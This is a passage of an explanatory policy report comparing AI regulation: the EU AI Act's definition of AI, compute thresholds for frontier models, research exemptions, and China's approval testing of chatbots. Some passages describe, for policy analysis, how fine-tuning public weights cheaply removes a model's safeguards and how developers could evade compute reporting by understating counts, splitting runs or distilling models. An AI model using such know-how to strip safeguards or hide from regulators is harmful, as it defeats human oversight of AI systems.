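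Castro's point about speed is stronger. Developers may work on a new model for only months, so even the 144 days that an average 510(k) takes could use up much of the time before the next model is released. Castro also argues that restrictions on American companies would not stop people from downloading models released abroad. Drug regulators can inspect factories and pharmacies, but thousands of people got Loop without going through either. Approval is therefore more likely to delay a company's official release than to stop a model whose weights are already public.

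The comparison is weakest on testing. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so a trial can estimate how often it helps or harms the patients who take it. That is much harder for a general-purpose model, partly because some users will look for harmful uses. A thousand harmless conversations are little evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the same model. The attacker's victims also never agreed to take part, unlike the patients in a drug trial or most of the people who installed Loop. The FDA's patience with Loop users is therefore a poor precedent for models that can help people break into others' computers.

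## The European Union's attempt to define an AI system

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever they operate. It overlaps with medical device law, but whereas American law classifies software as a medical device by its purpose, the AI Act requires a company to look first at how its software works to find out whether it is an AI system. The software's purpose then helps determine how strict the rules are.

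### What counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the legal definition into seven elements. Here is how they apply to an electronic thermostat with one fixed rule, which is to turn on the heating below 19°C:

| Element | How the Commission reads it | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on any computer, even a quantum or biological one | Yes |
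| Some level of autonomy | Produces an output that nobody controls by hand | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, because of the word "may" | Not needed |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that the developer wrote in, or that its behaviour reveals | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Derives its method from data or encoded knowledge | No |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Almost any useful output | Yes |
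| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Has some effect on its surroundings | Yes |

The thermostat fails only the inference requirement, because a person wrote its rule. Most ordinary software would also fail only that requirement, so inference is nearly the only part of the definition that separates AI from other code.

The Act uses "inference" more broadly than engineers, who usually mean running a finished model on new input. Its preamble describes a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and the Commission takes this to refer mainly to the stage when developers build the system. They can use machine learning or older methods that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by human experts. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

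Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, recounts that the first draft of the Act had an annex of AI techniques, including general statistics and optimisation. Critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. A later draft dropped the annex but still classed logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The final definition lists no techniques, and the preamble mentions only broad families such as machine learning, so the Commission had to explain how to distinguish AI from statistics.

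### From a spreadsheet to a language model

The Commission first published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The definition excludes a spreadsheet formula that adds 20% tax to a price, because a person typed in the rule. It also excludes software that averages survey answers or charts last month's sales.

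A routine that sorts customers by date of purchase is also outside the definition, but the guidelines are inconsistent here. The Commission lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations that logic-based AI systems use to reason. One of its examples is the early medical expert system, which applies rules collected from doctors to a patient's symptoms. People wrote all of those rules too. Perhaps the Commission sees a difference between carrying out one rule and chaining many together to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a program has moved from one to the other. It also counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques but excludes a classical chess program, which works by searching through possible moves.

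Linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits some data, causes the most trouble for the definition. Given the floor area and price of 500 flats, a computer might find that a flat costs about €30,000 plus €4,000 per square metre, and use this to estimate the price of the next one. The computer has derived a model from data, which is what the preamble describes. Yet the Commission appears to exclude both linear and logistic regression. It grants that such models can infer but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". This contradicts the preamble, according to which the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing.

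The Commission may not have meant to exclude regression. The sentence concerns systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and gives regression as an example of such a method. Poretschkin points out that developers fit nearly every machine-learning model by optimisation, usually by minimising its errors, so the sentence doesn't distinguish regression from other machine-learning models.

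Some other exclusions depend on what a model does, not on how it learned. The Commission excludes machine learning that approximates clouds or turbulence inside a physics-based weather forecast, although such a model may well be a neural network. It also excludes systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. It suggests that long use may be a sign of basic data processing, but this is a poor guide, since spam filters, the Commission's own example of supervised learning, have been in use since the 1990s.

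A language model clearly meets the definition because it learns from data and generates content. Karpathy's 200-line program from the first section would probably meet it too, even though it only generates made-up names.

### Two scorecards for the same borrowers

The treatment of regression matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, because many lenders rely on logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an event such as a missed loan payment. Poretschkin proposes a scale for cases like this, based on how much the data shape the program. At level 0, people write the whole rule. At level 1, people fix the form of the formula and its numbers come from the data. At level 2, the data also determine the choice among options that people listed in advance, such as which facts about a borrower to use. At level 3, the data determine the structure, as when a program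 grows its own decision tree. At level 4, the program also learns how to represent its input, as neural networks do.

| Example | Level | AI system under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | 0 | No |
| Sorting customers by date | 0 | No |
| Linear regression | 1 | Apparently not |
| Credit score with bands chosen by a person | 1 | Apparently not |
| Credit score with bands chosen from data | 3 | Yes |
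| Language model | 4 | Yes |

To compare the two kinds of credit score, Poretschkin built one of each from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, setting aside 30% for testing. A scorecard gives an applicant points for falling into certain bands, such as a range of monthly income. For one card, a program chose the bands that best separated people who defaulted from those who didn't, then added facts about the borrower one at a time as long as the predictions improved. For the other, a person studied tables of default rates and made these choices by hand. Logistic regression then set the points on both cards.

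The results were almost the same. Both cards added 8 points if none of a borrower's recent payments was one to two months late. One card subtracted 13 points for a single such payment and 28 for two or more, while the other subtracted 14 and 29. In random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the automated card ranked the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the handmade card 85.0%.

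If regression alone isn't AI, a lender could escape the high-risk duties by paying an analyst to choose the bands, with almost no loss of accuracy. Rejected applicants would be no better off. Small changes to the bands would not be enough. In Poretschkin's view, merging two of the program's income bands leaves the card at level 3, while replacing all the bands with ones chosen by a person removes the capability to infer.

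The scale doesn't settle how the law applies. Poretschkin is confident about levels 0, 3 and 4 but leaves 1 and 2 open, and a court could decide that fitting any numbers to data is inference. The scale also leaves out expert systems, and the rule that a system takes the level of its highest-level component is Poretschkin's own. One comparison on a fairly small dataset can't show that handmade scorecards always do as well.

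### The line between a model and a system

The Act gives some duties to suppliers of AI systems and others to suppliers of general-purpose models, but it has no basic definition of a model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for one elsewhere. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 were useful, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term and only 43 of a model. Most of the official definitions go back to work by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and carry over its ambiguities.

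Under one proposal, a model consists of its architecture and trained weights, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. Retraining the weights would therefore change the model, while adding a filter for harmful answers would change only the system. A researcher who publishes a file of weights has released a model, which becomes part of a system when a colleague adds a chat window.

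The distinction between a model and the system built around it can decide who is responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system they had built, not the language model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train it, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the model may still have contained the data.

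These cases show the problem but don't test the proposed solution, and privacy law would have determined the outcome of some of them under any definition. The practical version of the proposal covers only neural networks, so it doesn't help with the scorecards. The review of official documents focused on the EU, the United States and China.

### How often companies cannot classify their software

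Once a company has decided that its software is an AI system, it has to work out whether the system is high-risk. The German industry initiative appliedAI tried this in *AI Act* (2023) on 106 examples from a public library of AI uses in ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It judged one example possibly prohibited, 19 high-risk and 44 low-risk. It could not classify the other 42, or nearly 40%.

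The doubts behind this figure were about which systems are high-risk, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that nobody can tell what AI is. appliedAI did not know, for instance, whether bridge cameras that check passing trains for damage are a "safety component", since they are not part of the train. It also could not say when a suggestion to an employee becomes the allocation of a "task", or whether a bank that screens for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police.

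The true share of unclear cases is probably lower today. The study used drafts of the Act and included some descriptions with too little detail to support a decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the analysis predates a filter in the final Act that removes some listed uses from the high-risk category. European officials also told the group that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. The companies that helped design the method would be subject to the rules, which gave them a reason to notice every ambiguity.

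In a later study, *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large multinational company to classify AI systems under the final Act with a web tool. The researchers watched 11 of them at work, and these users often struggled to tell whether their own software met the definition of AI. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident about classifying a system with the tool alone. Classification was especially hard for people whose systems had many functions or were still under development, both of which are often true of research software.

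Of the other 67 participants, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside review, which can mean checking about 20 laws. The study covered one company and measured difficulty and confidence more than correctness. Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines, though they doubt that the guidelines remove the uncertainty.

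The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed one of the troublesome terms. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, so software that merely adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. The Commission's guidance on the high-risk category was still a draft that month, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

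### Research that needs no permission

The Act has two exemptions for research, and nobody has to apply for either. One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that both remained after the July changes.

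The exemption for work before release is much easier to apply, because an inspector needs to know only whether the developer has released the system, not whether the work was safety research or capabilities research. But it gives a company making a model more dangerous the same freedom as one making it safer. The main exception is a rule based on training compute, which requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the Commission, sometimes during training.

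A researcher could cross the limits of either exemption without noticing. A model goes on the market when somebody first supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A university that posts a model alongside a paper may therefore be treated differently from a company that posts the same file to attract customers. A system can also go into service within the organization that developed it. If a hospital develops a program for a study and then starts using it to decide which patients to treat first, the research exemption no longer applies.

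The word "sole" causes problems for tools with mixed purposes. Suppose a company builds a tool to detect when its AI systems deceive people, and wants to publish the results and use the tool in its products. The tool isn't solely for research, so the company has to rely on the exemption for work before release, which ends when it releases the products. A commercial chatbot also doesn't become exempt because a scientist uses it in an experiment.

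Losing an exemption changes little for most researchers. A separate provision exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, which cover things like chatbots and generated images. A tool for finding faults in a neural network will rarely fall into any of these categories.

### Tests on real people

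The exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A university group can try an exam-marking program on last year's papers without telling the authorities. The group needs permission to use the program to mark this year's students, because that would be testing a high-risk system on real people.

The group starts by writing a real-world testing plan, which sets out the test's aims and methods, whom it will involve, where and for how long it will run, and how the group will monitor it. Under Article 60 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the group sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence. There, the group must wait for explicit authorisation.

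The test can last up to six months, or up to twelve if the group notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the group must be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions.

When silence counts as approval, plans go ahead even if an authority has too few staff to read them by the deadline. If 15 plans arrive each month and officials can read only ten, about five a month will go ahead unread. Without the deadline, those five would join a growing backlog. Letting them through seems reasonable for a marking program whose mistakes a teacher can correct, but it would be a bad idea for a test that could do irreversible harm. The FDA's 30-day rule for trials of risky medical devices works in a similar way, though an ethics board must also approve those trials.

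### What the Act leaves to companies

Apart from these tests, a company does not need a regulator's approval before putting an AI system on the market, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains. The company decides for itself which risk category applies, identifies its duties and checks that it has met them. If the system is high-risk, the company also enters it in an EU database, which is closer to notification than to approval. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no duties under the Act.

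Outside bodies review only a few kinds of AI system. These include AI in products that already needed outside review, such as many medical devices. They also include biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, when the developer has not followed official technical standards. The reviewer is usually a private testing organisation that a government has designated.

Most enforcement comes after release. Authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and, under some conditions, read the source code. They can also fine a company or order it to withdraw a system. This avoids a queue for approval before release, but it depends on authorities being able to find violations and understand them.

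Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports that many member states were late in setting up national enforcement bodies. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet their duties were also late, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of 2026. This delay means more biometric systems need outside review, but governments are also late in arranging who will do it. In 2023, appliedAI had warned that missing standards could cause waits at certification bodies.

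The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. Only some of them work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

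Lawmakers responded in the July 2026 amendment by postponing the deadlines. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, had been due in August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products. Governments also got more time to open regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out a system under official supervision. The European Parliament and Council cited delays to standards and national arrangements as reasons for making changes. The postponement spares companies from complying with rules that had not been fully explained, but people who apply for loans or jobs will wait up to 16 months longer for the protection.

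### A broad definition or a list of uses

The best argument for a broad definition is that it lasts, whereas a list of techniques would have gone out of date and lawmakers might not have updated it fast enough. A broad definition also costs companies less than it might seem, because one that wrongly labels its spreadsheet as AI will usually have no extra duties. The main cost falls on companies whose software is close to a listed use, which may have to pay a lawyer to learn whether a familiar statistical method counts as AI.

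The scorecard example supports regulating software by how it is used. If the concern is unfair credit decisions, it makes little sense to regulate one scorecard and exempt another that is nearly identical. Poretschkin cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who argued in 2023 that AI regulation should not rely on a definition of AI at all. Wang and colleagues would regulate the whole chain of conditions that leads to a harm in a particular use, not just the software. For lending, the EU could drop the inference test and cover any automated score, although some of the Act's duties, such as those on training data, would be meaningless for a scorecard written entirely by hand.

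Once software meets the definition, the Act already regulates it mostly by use, which works less well for software with many uses. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that reviews leases for a law firm. If the firm uses it in a lawsuit, the agent may be doing something close to weighing evidence for a judge, which is a high-risk use, and its developer may never hear about the lawsuit. Lawmakers ran into this problem late in the negotiations, when they realised that developers of general-purpose models could not say what their models were for, so they wrote separate rules for those models.

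## Counting computation instead of reading code

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation training takes. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its developer has extra duties, regardless of the model's code or how people use it. Compute thresholds like this one are the main attempt so far to regulate AI without classifying code.

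### Six operations per weight per token

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes during training. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per weight per token.

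Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is just under two-thirds of the EU's threshold. For a later version with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have preferred. Karpathy's program from the first section reads about 7,000 characters in its 1,000 training steps, so it needs fewer than 200 million operations. Its code has the same main parts as a frontier model's, but anyone who counts the operations can easily tell the two apart.

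The count is less clear for a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them at a time and reads 15 trillion tokens. Counting the active weights gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and counting all of them gives 9 × 10²⁵. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the rules did not explain how to treat such models. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, so it is probably the right one for a law that counts operations, but the law should specify which figure developers must use.

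### What developers owe above the line

| Rule | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about current and planned training; report security measures and the results of red-teaming | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
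| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The American order may never have applied to a finished general-purpose model. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by that February.

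The EU presumes that a model above the computation threshold is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its number of users.

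The four rules mostly impose reporting duties, and none requires a developer to wait for official approval. The EU's rules go furthest because a developer must also reduce the risks it finds, but the developer decides when it has done enough and answers for that decision later. A government could attach a much heavier duty to the same computation threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a form of pre-approval in which only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems.

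### Why the number suits enforcement

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip many university groups use, can do 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A laboratory with eight of them would need about 127 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Nearly all academic safety work therefore falls below that threshold, and no official has to decide whether it is really safety work. A company would need more than 4,000 A100s to reach the threshold in three months, and in practice many more, because chips never run at full speed for long.

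Thousands of chips are hard to hide. If a developer rents them, the cloud company can confirm how much computation it used without seeing its code or data. Developers also plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how big the model (N) and its training dataset (D) will be before they start. A regulator can learn from those two numbers that a large model is coming before its abilities can be tested.

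The cost of large runs also keeps small developers below a computation threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a rather optimistic chip price. A company that can pay this can also afford the paperwork. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Even at the 2024 price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost less than 1% of that.

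### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. These correlations are all loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, then let the test results determine most of the safety measures. The EU already uses a similar filter for large online platforms. Those with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create, but the number of users does not determine what they must do about those risks.

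Hooker thought the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and small models were catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion.

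Much of this evidence concerns the number of parameters, which isn't the same as training compute, because developers often train small models on more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for the small Llama, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the better model took about a fifth of the computation. But both models were well below the EU's line, and neither was obviously dangerous, so the example shows that the proxy is crude but doesn't show that it missed anything important.

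Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as having less than 60% of the median income. Each year regulators would examine the models in the top 5 to 10% on an index of several measures. This would give regulators a steady workload, and the threshold would not become outdated. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be examined, and compute is useful in large part because it gives early warning.

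Heim and Koessler accepted that thresholds would miss some risky models and would need updating, and Hooker was willing to keep compute as one measure among several. But they disagreed about whether a compute threshold is good enough as a crude first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state, took a position close to Heim and Koessler's, treating any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Researchers had not settled the question by October 2025, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

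### More capability below the line

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ training operations to reach today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. These figures don't directly measure training compute, since prices also fall when chips improve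 or companies compete. They matter because the thresholds don't count computation done when a model is used, such as reasoning at length or trying a problem a thousand times and keeping the best answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

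Heim and Koessler answered that large models benefit from the same improvements, so the ranking of models should mostly survive. They also expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, it would do so gradually. Reinforcement learning has since challenged their view more than they expected. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and the developer's program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first long run on text, because later training usually added about 1% and, in the largest general-purpose case they knew of, 14%. By the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that "reasoning" models, which developers train this way, brought a one-off jump in performance and then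 improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The EU and California also count later training, which now looks like the better choice. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ puts the model over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler's count would have left the model out because it excludes the reinforcement learning.

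Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student learns much of what the teacher can do with far less computation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, notes that a student could stay under the 10²⁵ threshold and be nearly as capable as its teacher. The Commission could still designate the student on other evidence, but it would have to notice the model first. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

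Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, or train it a little further for a new purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, 1% is 3.8 × 10²³ operations, which is enough to remove the model's safeguards but far below any legal threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama. This exempts both a safety researcher who fine-tunes the model to study it and someone who wants help with a crime. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on one consumer chip were a year or less behind the frontier, so many people could fine-tune such a model at home.

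A developer could also cheat by reporting half the true number, or by splitting a run among sites too small to attract attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that rules on reporting chip clusters measure only their speed, so an evader could choose slower chips with plenty of memory. Understating the count is easier for a company that owns its data centre than for one that rents, because no cloud provider has a record. But while the duties stay light, a large company has little reason to risk fines and its reputation to avoid some reports. It would have more reason to cheat if exceeding the threshold meant waiting months for permission.

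### Where to move the line

These weaknesses all let capable models stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But raising it would reduce the work for the Commission's understaffed AI Office. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then. A single threshold can't solve both problems, so regulators will probably need to combine compute with another criterion.

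One possible measure is pre-training loss, which reflects better training methods as well as more computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models' loss and base shared safety standards on it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But outsiders can't check a loss figure from electricity use or cloud bills, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Other options are to test abilities directly, as the United States does with classified tests, or to adopt thresholds like those Anthropic has proposed.

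### Safety work on the largest models

Compute thresholds exempt most safety researchers from regulation because their experiments are small. But they don't distinguish safety research from capabilities research when the experiments are large. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although the safety-trained model is much less dangerous.

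Counting later training can discourage safety work. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses another 2 × 10²³ to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The safety training raises the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold for the EU's extra rules. Few models will ever be that close to the threshold, but when one is, its developer has a small reason to do less safety training.

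Some safety questions can only be studied on a frontier model. A method for detecting deception might work on a small model and fail on a large one, and the only way to find out is to try it on both. Outsiders who test a finished model have no duties under these laws because they do not train it, but they need the developer to give them access. California's law makes giving access a little easier. A developer that shares a model mainly so that others can evaluate it has not "deployed" it, so it need not publish its report first. This rule depends on the developer's purpose, which is a fairly safe test because the developer knows who is getting the model and why.

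California's law does cover a group that trains a model of that size for its own research, because it applies to anyone who has begun training with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if they never mean to release the result. New York's legislature exempted universities doing academic research in its 2025 bill, but hardly any university could afford a training run that large. In practice, the people who do safety research by training frontier models work for the companies that sell those models.

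For those people, current law mostly means that their findings go into a report. If a government required approval at the same computation threshold, a safety team that wanted to retrain a frontier model to remove a dangerous behavior would have to wait for approval, just like the team making it better at coding. A limit on the computation that companies may use for AI research would also restrict both teams, unless somebody could tell their experiments apart.

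## China's registration of AI services and India's withdrawn permission rule

China makes companies wait for official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, but they can train and test one without it. By the end of October 2026, China had approved 1,245 generative AI services. In March 2024, India announced that companies would need permission to offer "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later.

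### Who has to file in China

In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, issued interim measures on generative AI. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures cover anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an application programming interface (API) that other software can use. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

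In practice, officials apply that phrase to nearly every public chatbot and image generator, although it might seem to cover only services that could spread political messages. This is according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Some people in the industry said officials had also applied the phrase to products meant only for businesses.

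The measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Nobody has to apply for this exclusion. Like the EU's exemption for work before release, it spares officials from judging whether a project is safety research, but it also covers a laboratory making a model better at hacking.

Many academic models probably stay within the exclusion. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 count by the news outlet 36Kr of 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed filing. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. But a university that opened an experimental chatbot to the public to see how people use it would probably have to file.

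The exclusion helps researchers less if they test other people's models. Under a national standard for these services, providers should suspend users who keep entering illegal or "unhealthy" material, with no exception for research. Outside red-teamers enter such material on purpose, so they could lose their accounts, as Southen did at Midjourney.

### How filing became approval

At first, companies filed only to notify the regulator. Under a rule that took effect in March 2022, companies that recommend videos, news or products by algorithm had to file details within ten working days after launching the service. The 2023 measures refer back to that rule and don't explicitly require companies to wait for an answer before launching a chatbot.

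Officials nevertheless began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. By 2024 a company needed two filings for a public chatbot. The first, the older algorithm filing, was largely a formality. For the second, the company gave officials test accounts before launch. If officials disliked the model's answers, the company adjusted the model and officials tested it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

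Scholars have disagreed about whether China's registration of AI services amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that lawyers had seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thought regulators were treating registration more like licensing. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because a company can't launch one until officials accept its filing.

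The written rules had meanwhile become milder. The April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final measures require providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Companies were finding it harder to launch, even though anyone comparing the two texts would have concluded that China was relaxing its control.

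A company applies to its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the national office for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, an extract from a WIRED article. Bit Wise reported conflicting accounts of whether local offices also ran their own tests, and some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside testers.

### The questions a model has to answer

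The national standard, in force since November 2025, gives companies detailed methods for the security assessment. It lists 31 risks, and companies write banks of questions about them. The figures below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000, checked by people, and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% acceptable |
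| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

China's review covers political content as well as safety. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism and pornography. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine.

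A chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer has to train it to give acceptable answers, which makes approval hard to interpret as a sign of safety. If a model needed three rounds of changes, outsiders can't tell whether it had been explaining how to hurt someone or describing the 1989 protests too frankly.

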